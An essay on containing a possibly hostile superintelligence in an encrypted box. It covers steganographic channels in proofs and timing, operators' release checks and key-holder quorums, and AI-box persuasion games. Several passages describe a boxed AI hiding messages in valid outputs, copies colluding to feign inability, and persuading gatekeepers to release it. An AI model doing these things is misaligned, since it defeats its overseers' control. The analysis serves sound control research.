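An AI that can choose any one of N messages conveys log₂ N bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its choice. A choice among eight messages conveys three bits. A box that releases only "proved" or "not proved" has two possible messages, so each run conveys at most one bit, and R runs convey at most R bits. Ten runs can produce 1,024 different sequences of results.

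An AI has less control over these bits than you might infer from the numbers. It can turn a pass into a fail by withholding a proof, but if the checker is sound, it can't get a pass for a false theorem or one it can't prove. Other things that people outside can observe may convey much more information.

| What people outside can see | Most the AI can convey |
|---|---|
| The result of one yes-or-no run | 1 bit |
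| The results of 80 yes-or-no runs | 80 bits |
| Which second of an hour the AI finishes in | 12 bits |
| The length of an answer of up to a million characters | 20 bits |
| One of 1,000 acceptable answers | 10 bits |
| A 17-million-line proof with one free choice between two options every 100 lines | 170,000 bits |

The last row is a cautious guess about how much freedom a proof allows. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge as saying that his Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Sernau's group published a more readable version of about 300,000 lines as well as the short one, so there are at least three acceptable proofs of very different lengths. At 170,000 bits, an AI could hide about seven pages of text in a valid proof.

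Fixed running times and lengths remove two of these channels. Christiano's design accepts an answer only within a set time, such as ten minutes, and always reports the result exactly when that time ends. The machines can pad every answer to the same length.

Reducing the number of acceptable answers is harder. A fixed program could rewrite the proof before release, renaming its variables and removing unused steps, but the AI would still have chosen the argument itself. Asking for the shortest proof wouldn't help, because when a proof is long, it is impractical to check that no shorter one exists.

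Christiano tried to narrow the choice with a series of yes-or-no questions, each put to a new copy of the AI. For a proof of up to a trillion characters, the operators would need about 40 questions to find the shortest length at which the AI could produce a proof, since each answer halves the range. They would then add random constraints, such as requiring a randomly chosen set of the proof's bits to contain an even number of 1s. Each constraint rules out about half of the remaining proofs, so ten would reduce 1,000 proofs to about one. With about 40 more questions, the operators would find how many constraints the AI could satisfy, and they could then release the one remaining proof.

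This works only if every copy answers honestly, which Christiano hoped to ensure with rewards and punishments. But the copies could all pretend they couldn't satisfy even one constraint. The operators would then drop the constraints and release whichever proof the AI chose. Christiano later added a note to the post saying the scheme "doesn't work at all".

A more reliable remedy is to ask a question that has only one correct answer and to keep the proof inside the box. The operators might ask for the length of the shortest route through 500 cities. The AI would submit a number and a proof that no shorter route exists. V would check both, but the holders would decrypt only the number. The proof is withheld because the AI may have countless valid proofs to choose from, whereas only one number is correct.

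People can therefore get much more information from a box than the AI can choose to send. The prime factors of a 1,000-digit number, written in ascending order, contain thousands of bits, but the AI cannot choose any of the digits. When the answer is unique, treating every bit of the output as part of the AI's message exaggerates the danger.

Terrisse would still allow very little out. He thinks 65,536 bits, or 8,192 characters, would be more than enough for a superintelligence to persuade someone to release it. He expects that even 256 bits, or 32 characters of ordinary text, closely examined by people outside, would be too many. He gives no argument for the exact figure, and it is hard to see how he could, since nobody knows what such a system could do with 32 characters. The limit also makes more sense for a message the AI writes freely than for the results of 256 exact tests.

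A reader asked Terrisse why anyone would run an AI whose output they couldn't see, and how they would know whether it had worked. He replied that he doesn't think running a superintelligence is ever useful, and that the box is there to limit the damage if somebody runs one anyway. That answer isn't enough for people who hope to get some work out of the AI.

The Riemann hypothesis gives some idea of how useful a single bit would be. Many results in number theory, and some in computing, depended on a more general version of the hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof also covers. A box that had released only the word "proved" would have settled them all. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that mathematicians had long assumed the hypothesis was true. They are now studying the proof for its methods, which a single bit would not have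 revealed. One of them, Michael Rubinstein, has already explained the main argument in 15 steps and traced an unexpected connection between prime numbers and elliptic curves.

### Answers that no program can check

Exact tests exist for proofs, prime factors, timetables that must satisfy a list of constraints, and software that must match a formal specification. But a test covers only what its designers put into it. Christiano warned that a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. Such a program would pass a test of its predictions and do its harm when somebody ran it.

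Most of what people would want from a very capable AI has no exact test. Whether advice is good depends on what happens after people follow it, so a plan to prevent a war or reform an economy can't come with a proof that it will work. The operators could limit the AI's answer to a choice among four options they had written themselves, which would convey only two bits of information. But this wouldn't ensure a good choice, and if one of the options would be disastrous, the AI could still recommend it.

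One of Christiano's readers suggested letting the AI write a textbook on how to build safe AI. Researchers would read it and write their own version for the next group, and so on, in the hope that repeated rewriting would remove any manipulation in the original. Christiano replied that if he could write a textbook that hijacked its readers' minds, he could also have them write an equally destructive one for the next group.

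The operators could use another AI as the judge, but *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows that there are theoretical limits to what any filter outside a model can catch.

Christiano's original example, a claim that another AI is safe, falls in between. It would have an exact test if someone could define "safe" precisely. The plan is useful only if people can build a hostile superintelligence and verify an AI that it designed, but can't yet build a safe AI directly. In a comment on the 2010 post, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that all three were very unlikely to be true at once.

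He had in mind proofs that preserve good intentions. Relatively trustworthy people would build a fairly simple AI, and the proofs would ensure that it kept its original purpose through a billion changes to its own code. Such proofs can't give an AI a good purpose if it didn't start with one. People would need considerably stronger methods to verify a finished AI from a hostile designer, and he thought that by the time they had them, they could probably build a safe AI themselves.

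Christiano replied that people were very unlikely to be able to build a safe AI before a dangerous one. He also thought that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would need only a formal language in which they could define safety and the superintelligence could find a proof, even if they didn't know how to prove an AI safe themselves. V could reject every design that came without a proof, including many safe designs. Christiano admitted that stating the goal formally might be as hard as the original problem.

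Events since then support Christiano on finding proofs. An AI has helped to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had eluded mathematicians for more than 160 years, and ordinary software checked it in minutes. But experts had long agreed on a short, exact statement of the hypothesis, and they could test the formal version against statements they knew to be equivalent. Nobody has a comparable statement of what makes an AI safe, or a list of equivalents to test it against. If the definition left something out, a hostile AI could design a dangerous successor that satisfied it exactly, and a flawless proof checker would accept the design.

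Another commenter suggested the more modest use of giving the AI only the parts of the problem that have a secure test. A research group might ask for proofs about how a proposed training method behaves, or for software that provably meets its specification, while its own researchers design the safe AI. Christiano's readers expected such subproblems to be rare. Such problems may be more common now that AI can prove much harder theorems, but people still have to find them and state them correctly.

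## Binding the key holders to the check

A release check does not stop a quorum of key holders from decrypting an answer that failed the check, an answer that never went through it, or the AI itself. The operators can give the holders a rule and rely on them to follow it, or they can try to replace the key with one that works only on approved outputs.

### A rule the holders can follow

The key holders' rule would be to decrypt only what the agreed program produced from the agreed input. If the machines multiply the answer by the result of the check, a rejected answer is already zeros when it reaches the holders, so they only need to know where the ciphertext came from and don't have to judge the answer. They can confirm which input was used by keeping a hash (a short fingerprint) of the encrypted AI from before the run.

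Repeating the run is the simplest way to find out. Zama does this for confidential payments on the Ethereum blockchain. Three operators carry out each encrypted computation separately, and the system accepts the result that most of them report. Thirteen organisations hold shares of the decryption key. According to Zama's *KMS*, a gateway first confirms that the requester has permission to see the value. The holders then fetch the ciphertext, verify it and decrypt it together. At least nine take part, but the security guarantee holds only if at most four holders are dishonest, so fewer than nine might be enough for a theft.

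Two of Zama's three operators could get a false result accepted, but the ciphertexts are public, so anyone who repeated the computation would expose them. A box's operators could hardly publish an encrypted copy of a dangerous AI. They would have to choose a few groups to repeat the run in private, and key holders without their own data centre would have to trust what those groups reported.

### Proofs of correct evaluation

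Verifiable FHE would let each holder use a laptop to check the machines' work. The machines send a short proof with the result, and they could have produced that proof only by carrying out the agreed steps. To make the proof, they usually turn a log of the computation into polynomials, chosen so that certain ones are equal only if every step is right.

Comparing polynomials takes little work because two different ones agree at only a few points. Suppose the machines claim that (7 + 3x)(2 + 5x) = 14 + 8x + 15x² modulo 17. A holder picks x = 4 at random. The left side is 10 and the right side is 14, so the claim is false (the middle term should be 7x). Two different polynomials of degree two can agree at no more than two of the 17 points. With 64-bit numbers and polynomials of degree one million, a false claim survives a random test at most about once in 18 trillion tries. The machines must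 commit to their polynomials before they learn the point, or they could choose polynomials that pass the test there.

FHE is a poor fit for these proofs. Most proof systems do arithmetic modulo a large prime, but FHE works on long polynomials and repeatedly rounds them to control the noise. It also stores each polynomial in two forms, one for fast multiplication and one for checking that its coefficients are small enough, and the proof has to show that the two forms match. Older methods repeat the whole conversion inside the proof, while *Northstar* (Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues, 2026) compares the two forms at a random point.

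Tremblay Thibault and Walter (2024), in *Towards Verifiable FHE in Practice*, were the first to prove a full bootstrapping, the operation that removes noise during a computation. The table compares their result with later ones, including two versions of a rival system, HasteBoots. The machines differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Time to prove one bootstrapping | Time to check | Size of proof |
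|---|---|---|---|
| Tremblay Thibault and Walter | Under 20 minutes | Under 10 ms | 0.2 MB |
| HasteBoots, fast version | 3.3 s | 227 ms | 162.5 MB |
| HasteBoots, compact version | 106 s | 4.6 ms | 4.9 MB |
| Yeoh and colleagues | 7.3 s | 32 ms | 0.84 MB |

Computing one encrypted logic gate, including its bootstrapping, takes 71 milliseconds, and generating the newest proof of that work takes about 100 times as long. A holder gains little from a proof of a single gate, since recomputing the gate takes only about twice as long as checking the proof. Proofs are more useful for long computations, because the time to check a proof grows much more slowly than the time to repeat the work. If the factor of 100 held for a release check that took a day to run, generating the proof would take over three months on the same machine, although the operators could spread the work over many machines.

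Proofs for encrypted neural networks are at an earlier stage. In *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) tested networks with 30 inputs and two outputs, which need between 48 and 192 multiplications of ciphertexts. One major part of the proof took between 84 seconds and just under six minutes on a single processor thread, and they estimated the rest. The total comes to minutes, even though these networks are tiny compared with a language model. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* covers only matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic. If the matrices are large enough, the person who asked for the product can check the proof faster than they could multiply the unencrypted matrices themselves.

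The machines could avoid most of this work by proving only the release check and the multiplication that follows it, not the AI's run. A rejected answer would still come out as zeros, but a thief could use the check to steal the key. The thief would take an acceptable answer and add a forged ciphertext that encodes one bit of the key. The answer would still pass if the bit is 0, but a 1 would spoil the answer and make it fail. Each result reveals one bit, so stealing a 1,024-bit key would take about 1,024 requests. Cascudo and colleagues mention key-recovery attacks as one reason to want verifiable FHE. The holders would have to require a proof of the whole run or allow very few decryptions.

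### What election trustees do

In verifiable online elections, trustees already share the key to the votes and are supposed to use it on only one ciphertext. IACR's *About the Helios System* describes how an association of cryptographers uses the voting system Helios, which combines all the encrypted ballots into one ciphertext containing their total. The trustees decrypt only that ciphertext.

The combining uses ElGamal encryption. In the earlier toy version, a yes could be 8 and a no could be 1. Multiplying the ciphertexts of two yes votes and a no gives an encryption of 8 × 1 × 8 = 64. Since 64 is 8², the trustees who decrypt it learn that there were two yes votes, but not who cast them. Any trustee can repeat the multiplication from the published ballots to check that the ciphertext they are given is the encrypted total. But the key that decrypts the total would also decrypt any single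 ballot.

In practice trustees seldom check. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, looked at how several election systems manage their keys and found that trustees rarely have the tools or expertise to act independently. Usually the organisers provide the software and devices, and the trustees follow the organisers' instructions. If a curious organiser asked for a few extra decryptions, probably nobody would notice.

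In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens served as trustees in a 2022 election with 113 ballots. Each had a device that needed their fingerprint, but the election administrator kept the devices in safes, together with thumb drives holding copies of the keys. A Belgian university took more care by having its trustees generate their keys on laptops without hard disks or network connections, using a program short enough for outside experts to review during the ceremony. Switzerland's postal service runs its four key-holding machines on four different operating systems, so that one flaw is less likely to affect them all. However, the teams in charge all seem to work under the same authority.

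A box's key holders would face the same pressures and have a harder check to carry out, because an AI's run is not as easy to repeat as a multiplication of ballots. This difficulty is the best argument for paying for proofs, which a holder could check in moments with a verifier from a supplier they chose. If all seven holders used the verifier that the operators gave them, one false "valid" result would deceive them all.

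### Letting the hardware decide

Benaloh and colleagues suggest giving the trustees' job to secure enclaves, which are sealed areas inside a processor. An enclave can keep a key out of reach of the processor's owner and sign an attestation, a statement of which program it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates. In their design, several enclaves hold the shares, decrypt whatever the administrator submits and log every decryption. After the election, each enclave attests that it has erased its share, and auditors review the logs.

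Auditing afterwards may be enough to deter a curious election official, but a box's operators can't take back a harmful output once someone has read it, so the key holders' enclaves would have to check the proof before decrypting. The enclave program could be public, and a corrupt holder would have to break the chip to bypass the check. Zama already requires its holders to run their part of the decryption in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, and argues that misusing the shares would take collusion between Amazon and several holders.

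However, someone could break the chip. By 2024 researchers had published at least 43 attacks on secure enclaves. One of the newer attacks cited by Yeoh and colleagues taps the connection between the processor and its memory, which is easiest for somebody who has the machine in their building, as a key holder would. Someone may also be able to restore an enclave to an earlier state so that its use of the key doesn't appear in the log. Using chips from several manufacturers would at least prevent one flaw from exposing every share.

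### Keys that open only one kind of result

The remaining methods don't depend on anyone following a rule, because nobody holds a key that would let them break it. All of these methods exist in theory, but none can yet handle the kind of check a box would need.

In **functional encryption**, the owner of a master key can derive a separate key for any function f. Someone who uses that key on an encryption of x learns f(x) and nothing else about x. A hospital could give a researcher a key that reveals the average of its patients' ages but no single age. For a box, x would be the AI's code, and f would run the code for a fixed time, check the answer, and return the answer if it passes and zeros otherwise.

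The holder of the master key could still derive a key for the function that returns x unchanged, which would open the box. *Homomorphic Functional Encryption* (Nuoskala, Abdinasibfar and colleagues, 2026) calls this person a central point of trust and uses homomorphic encryption to reduce the problem. A box's operators might derive one key and then destroy the master key.

Functional encryption is practical for simple functions such as weighted sums, but not for programs in general. Sora and Enrico's *MachinaIO*, a proposal for making such tools usable, cites a 2017 test in which one likely bottleneck took 9.4 seconds for a tree of about 1,000 logic gates, only ten layers deep. An AI would need many trillions of gates.

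**Witness encryption** locks a message with a statement instead of a key. Anyone who has a proof of the statement, called a witness, can decrypt the message. For example, anyone who proved the Riemann hypothesis within a set number of lines of formal logic could read a message locked with it. If the statement is false, no witness exists, and no one can ever decrypt the message, including the person who locked it.

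The operators of a box could lock the FHE key with the statement "the agreed run ended in a pass". But the locked message has to be fixed before the AI has written anything, so it can't be the answer itself. A pass would release the whole key, which would decrypt everything anyone had saved from the box. The method would be safe only if the operators had deleted everything except the approved answer.

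**Program obfuscation** rewrites a program so that people can run it but can't see what is inside. It could turn the whole release procedure into a file that anyone may have.

1. The operators write a short program that contains the FHE secret key.
2. The program takes a ciphertext and a proof that the ciphertext came from the agreed run and check.
3. If the proof is valid, it decrypts the ciphertext and returns the result. If not, it returns nothing.
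4. The operators obfuscate the program and destroy every other copy of the key.

This comes close to the restricted key Christiano suggested in 2010. He wrote in a comment under his post that obfuscating a program with the key built in would be enough. He thought this was probably impossible on ordinary computers, though he had some evidence that quantum computers could do it.

He had reason to be pessimistic, because Boaz Barak and colleagues had proved that no method can obfuscate every program so well that its users learn nothing beyond its outputs. That result did not rule out a weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts. This form guarantees only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

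Cryptographers found a way to hide a key using this guarantee. The machines run everything twice, under two different FHE keys, and prove that both results come from the same computation. A program that decrypts the first result and one that decrypts the second then always give the same output, so nobody can tell which key the obfuscated program contains. Anyone who could extract the first key would be able to tell, so nobody can extract it. The argument requires that no false proof exists. Short proofs don't meet this condition, because false ones exist but are too hard to find, so using them requires stronger assumptions. Witness encryption has the same difficulty.

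### How far off obfuscation is

Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate method for obfuscating all programs in 2013, three years after Christiano's post, and it ran on ordinary computers. The early methods were far too inefficient to be practical. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* cites an analysis in which the size of the obfuscated program grew with the 10.92th power of the original's size, which the analysts reduced to the fifth power. For a program of size 1,000, this reduces the obfuscated size from about 10³³ to 10¹⁵.

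The assumptions behind obfuscation have improved as well. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai based obfuscation on well-studied problems, but a large quantum computer could solve one of them. Newer lattice-based designs avoid that weakness but rely on more recent assumptions, and researchers have found counterexamples to some versions of these.

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, say that obfuscation remains far from practical. Earlier methods had to repeat a computationally heavy encryption procedure for every bit of input, and theirs uses simple matrix products instead. But *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* says that the team's software is at a very early stage and that practical obfuscation is still a long way off.

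FHE does the long computation outside the release program, which only has to check a proof and decrypt. But the program must take the whole proof as input. Sora and Enrico put lattice-based proofs at more than 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, while in June 2025 their software could handle only a few bits of input. To match the theory, some of the parameters would also have to double with each additional bit. They plan to ignore that requirement until they build something for real use, since nobody knows of an attack on the smaller parameters. PSE's *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap of a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, lists the project as 10% complete and sets a target of at least 64 bits of input, while a 10-kilobyte proof is 1,250 times as long as 64 bits.

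In May 2026 the team announced a series of articles on PSE's site called *Circuit-specific decryption keys for FHE*, a title that could describe the restricted key Christiano suggested sixteen years earlier. Such a key is still at the research stage, with working toy examples, so a box built in the next few years would have to depend on rules, proofs and hardware instead.

### Apple's photo scanner

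Apple designed a system for ordinary phones in which decryption depended on automated checks. The system, announced in August 2021, was meant to look for known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people uploaded to iCloud, without examining anyone's other photos.

1. The phone computes a fingerprint of each photo, called a NeuralHash, which is meant to stay the same if somebody resizes or compresses the picture. It compares this with a disguised list of fingerprints of known images, without learning whether they match.
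2. The phone uploads the photo with a voucher. The voucher contains a small copy of the photo, encrypted under a key unique to the account, and one share of that key. An outer layer of encryption opens only if the fingerprint is on the list.
3. Apple's server opens the outer layer for matching photos and collects a share from each. With too few shares, it learns nothing about the key.
4. Once 30 photos match, the server can rebuild the key and decrypt the small copies of those photos. An employee looks at them before Apple reports the account.

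Apple's design used Shamir secret sharing, but the quorum was a set number of matching photos instead of a group of people. Nobody at Apple could open a voucher before enough photos matched, even if bribed or threatened, because the missing shares were still locked inside vouchers that didn't match.

Apple found three false matches in a test of 100 million photos. It assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and said the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be below one in a trillion per year. The arithmetic is sound if false matches are independent accidents. A library of a million photos would then have one false match on average, and the chance of 30 false matches would be around 10⁻³³.

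False matches can also be deliberate. Within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and published it, and within hours other people had made pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Someone could send a victim 30 harmless pictures built to match. Apple answered that a second, secret fingerprint on its server and the human reviewers would catch them. The problem is worse for a release check. An error rate measured on ordinary answers is almost no guide to the error rate on answers from an AI that is looking for the check's errors, and requiring 30 passes instead of one doesn't help if the same trick works 30 times.

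Critics worried even more about the list, because phone owners couldn't inspect it and a government might order Apple to add pictures of protests or banned symbols. More than 90 civil-society organisations asked Apple to drop the plan. Apple promised to refuse such orders and to include only fingerprints supplied independently by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. It postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance.

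### Who writes the check and makes the key

Apple's cryptography would have prevented its staff from opening vouchers early, but it would have let whoever controlled the list decide what counted as a match. Similarly, a box with a restricted key is only as safe as the check inside it. If whoever wrote the check hid an exception in it, the box would enforce that exception as strictly as the other rules.

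The operators can have several groups write the check, much as Apple proposed to do with its list. If three groups each write a check and an answer has to pass all three, a hidden exception in one check isn't enough to let an answer through. But any one group could block every answer by writing a check that always fails.

Whoever makes the restricted key by building the FHE key into a program could keep a copy of the FHE key. To prevent this, the holders can create the FHE key together, so that none of them ever knows it, and then obfuscate the program in a joint computation. Cryptographers working on obfuscation want this ceremony to be secure as long as at least one participant is honest. The participants have to resist pressure only until they have erased their contributions, whereas a quorum has to resist it for as long as the ciphertexts exist.

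Ceremonies can fail without anyone noticing. Cortier and colleagues published a key-generation protocol that they said worked for any k and n, but Benaloh and colleagues found that it is insecure when most of the holders are dishonest. In a group of three, two dishonest holders can choose a public key whose secret they already know, and the third sees nothing unusual. Belenios, a voting system that cites the protocol, was not affected because its designers had added another proof.

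A finished obfuscated program is also hard to take back. If someone finds a bug in the check, a quorum can refuse to decrypt anything more, but anyone with a copy of the obfuscated program can keep running it as often as they like. In a reply to *Does FHE deserve this much attention?*, one commenter says that obfuscation can replace a committee only for programs that encrypt each private output to a key its recipient chose and give no combined result if anyone's input is missing.

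The operators could therefore keep the quorum as well. They would build the AI's hash into the obfuscated program so that it accepted only runs of that AI, and the program would encrypt each approved answer to the holders' shared key instead of returning it in readable form. The holders couldn't read a rejected answer even if they all colluded, and if a bug in the check let a deceptive answer through, k of them would still have to consent before anyone could read it.

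## Whether a quorum is harder to persuade than one person

Even if a box has a restricted key, the key holders may still vote on whether anyone should read an approved answer. Someone who wants a harmful answer released then has to persuade k people instead of one. How much harder that is depends on how easily each holder gives in and whether the holders tend to give in together.

### Holders who decide separately

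Say that a holder yields when they agree to a release they should have refused, and let p be the chance that any one holder yields to a given request. If the holders decide independently, the chance that exactly i of the n holders yield is

C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. The quorum fails if k or more holders yield, so its chance of failing is the sum of these terms from i = k to i = n.

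If each holder in a 3-of-5 quorum yields independently with probability p = 0.1, the chance that exactly three yield is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. The chance is 0.045% for exactly four and 0.001% for all five. The chance that at least three yield is therefore 0.856%, compared with 10% for a single holder.

| Chance that each holder yields | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
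| 2-of-3 quorum fails | 2.8% | 22% | 50% | 78% | 97% |
| 3-of-5 quorum fails | 0.9% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 99% |
| 5-of-7 quorum fails | 0.02% | 3% | 23% | 65% | 97% |
| 5-of-5 quorum fails | 0.001% | 0.2% | 3% | 17% | 59% |

If each key holder independently gives in to a persuader 70% of the time, a 3-of-5 quorum gives in 84% of the time, so it is easier to persuade than a single holder. The persuader needs only three of the five holders, and on average 3.5 give in.

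In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that explains the turning point at 50%. A 3-of-5 quorum is like a jury of five for which the right verdict is to refuse. If each juror independently reaches the right verdict more than half the time, a majority is right more often than a single juror, and a larger jury does better still. If each juror is right less than half the time, both effects reverse.

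Requiring more than a majority raises the turning point. A 5-of-7 quorum is harder to persuade than one person until p reaches about 74%, and a 5-of-5 quorum is harder at any p below 100%. But the same table applies to good answers if p is the chance that each holder approves one. If each holder approves 90% of good answers, a 3-of-5 quorum would release 99% of them and a 5-of-5 quorum only 59%.

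### Holders who give way together

Real holders read the same briefings and know the same people. Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have a similar problem with backup pumps, since one flood can stop all of them. A simple correction, the beta-factor model, attributes a fraction β of each pump's failures to a common cause that disables every pump at once. For a quorum the formula becomes

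P = βp + (1 − βp) × Q

where Q is the chance of failure from the earlier formula, with (1 − β)p in place of p.

Suppose that 3 points of each holder's 10% come from a common cause, so β = 0.3. With the remaining 7%, Q for a 3-of-5 quorum is 0.31%, so P is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0031, or 3.3%. That is nearly four times the figure for independent holders. Raising k hardly helps, because a 5-of-5 quorum would still fail 3.0% of the time.

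For key holders, the common cause might be a false intelligence report, a doctored screen or an argument that convinces them all. They can also fail together without any such event, because they are all judging the same request. Suppose nine requests in ten are weak and sway each holder about 3% of the time, while the tenth is very persuasive and sways each holder 70% of the time. Each holder still decides alone and yields to about 10% of requests on average. A 3-of-5 quorum then fails 8.4% of the time, almost as often as one person, because nearly all its failures come from the very persuasive requests.

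Holders who vote in turn can also influence one another. Suppose each yields 10% of the time if nobody before them has yielded, 30% if one person has and 50% if two have. The 3-of-5 quorum then fails 9.1% of the time. Influence could also lower the failure rate, if a holder who spots a flaw in the argument warns the rest.

### The AI-box games

Nobody has measured p for a key holder and a dangerous AI. The oldest attempt to find out whether people would give way is a role-play that Yudkowsky began in 2002, after people told him that nothing an AI could say would make them release it. One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, and they exchange typed messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper wins by refusing until the end and doesn't need a good reason to refuse. The AI's player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the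 wrong words doesn't count as a release.

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake. Both let him out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he describes three later games he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

Other people have played with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the AI and once as the Gatekeeper, after an earlier loss as the AI. He believed that only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, out of a great many games, and regarded such wins as exceptions. A reader then pointed out another. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* also describes a win for the AI.

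This is poor evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls it "strictly anecdotal". The rules forbid either player to reveal what was said unless both consent. He wanted to keep onlookers from reading the winning argument and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them. That is a fair concern, but the secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging how closely the games resemble a real decision. The players are volunteers, often curious about losing, and nothing terrible happens if they do. On the other hand, a human playing the AI isn't a superintelligence and can't pay anybody.

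Yudkowsky won three games out of five. Even if those games were typical, a sample this small would be compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A 3-of-5 quorum would fail 3% of the time at the bottom of that range and 99.9% of the time at the top, so the games don't show whether a gatekeeper's chance of being persuaded is above or below Condorcet's turning point.

They also leave out what a box's operators could change. The rules allow only one gatekeeper, who may not insist that the AI also convince a committee. Yudkowsky listed committees among the variants others might try, including one in which the AI can talk to each gatekeeper secretly and the gatekeepers may report those conversations, truthfully or not. The rules also remove the benefit of waiting. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI's player can announce that the week has passed and carry on.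 Yet SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, later decided that he had been wrong to do so. His state of mind had lasted quite a while, so he didn't put the decision down to a momentary lapse.

### What experiments have measured

Controlled experiments give firmer numbers, but for much less important decisions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after. Some people instead read a 200-word model-written message. Conversations changed people's views by 2.9 to 3.6 points more than the messages did, or 41% to 52% more, which implies that a message alone changed them by about 7 points.

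A boxed AI's answer is more like the message than the conversation, because the AI can't respond to a holder's doubts until someone runs it again. But in the same study, giving the models information about the person they were talking to added only 0.43 points on average. An AI may therefore be able to persuade five holders with one answer almost as well as with five tailored ones.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes the most demanding comparison between AI and human persuaders. In three of its experiments, a total of 4,055 participants talked by text with either an AI or a human who argued for a position on British policy, and they did not know which it was. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

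| Human persuaders | How much further AI moved opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. If holders were persuaded at these rates, a 3-of-5 quorum would fail 46% of the time against an AI and between 9% and 22% of the time against a person. A 5-of-5 quorum would fail only 2.5% of the time even against the AI.

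These rates are probably too high for key holders facing today's systems. Survey respondents lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and some of the 48% would have given a different answer the second time anyway. A key holder has a rule to follow and knows that people will try to talk them out of it.

An AI's effect on people's opinions is a poor guide to its effect on what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a short conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the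 cause, but got signatures mainly from people who already supported it.

For a quorum, this suggests paying attention to key holders who already want the answer but have held back. A researcher who has waited years for a cure may need much less persuasion to decrypt one than a colleague who thinks the project is a mistake. But signing a petition is a small act, and nobody has run such an experiment with a decision as serious as opening a box.

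Before the boxed AI has released anything, encryption prevents it from communicating with the key holders, but outsiders who want the answer can use other AI systems to try to persuade each holder separately. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience knows and trusts. For a key holder, a persuasive colleague might still be a greater danger than an AI.

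### Watching other people agree

There is less evidence about groups. In the experiment in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants joined a discussion in which an AI acted as a second listener. They changed their views more if the AI accepted the argument partway through than if it remained unconvinced. The AI's presence alone did not produce this effect. If key holders respond to each other in the same way, they should vote without seeing the others' votes.

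Secret votes conflict with the best reason for having a group, that one member may notice what the others missed. The holders could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and discussion by each writing down a provisional decision and their reasons before they talk. That would put any doubts on record before the group starts to agree.

A holder with doubts can still be silenced by more senior holders. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes how power differences in a group suppress minority opinions, and how appointing someone to argue the other side can seem inauthentic and make the group less accepting of that person. The study instead tested AI-generated counterarguments with 48 people in 12 groups of four. This remedy would be awkward for a boxed AI because all the holders would read a second AI's arguments, and a flaw in that AI would be a new common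 cause of error.

### What the holders see, and when

In a cryptographic box, the AI's chance to influence the holders changes from one stage to the next.

| Stage | What the holders see | What could sway several of them at once |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during the run | Briefings, news and other people's arguments | A false report or a gifted advocate |
| After the release check | Pass or fail | What other people say the result means |
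| After a release | The answer, if they are among its readers | The AI's own words |
| Before a later run | Earlier answers and their results | The AI's words, or reliance on its help |

So the holders make their first decision to release an answer before they have read any of it. They may still get that decision wrong, but the answer's text can't have persuaded them. The AI's persuasive ability starts to matter with the next decision, such as whether to ask a follow-up question, run the AI for longer or decrypt an answer that failed the check.

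One released answer can therefore persuade a whole quorum only if the holders read it or hear about it from someone who has, their shares still work, and something remains for those shares to decrypt. Five holders reading the same page are then in the same position as the committee that receives a brilliant request. The operators can try to remove any of these three conditions.

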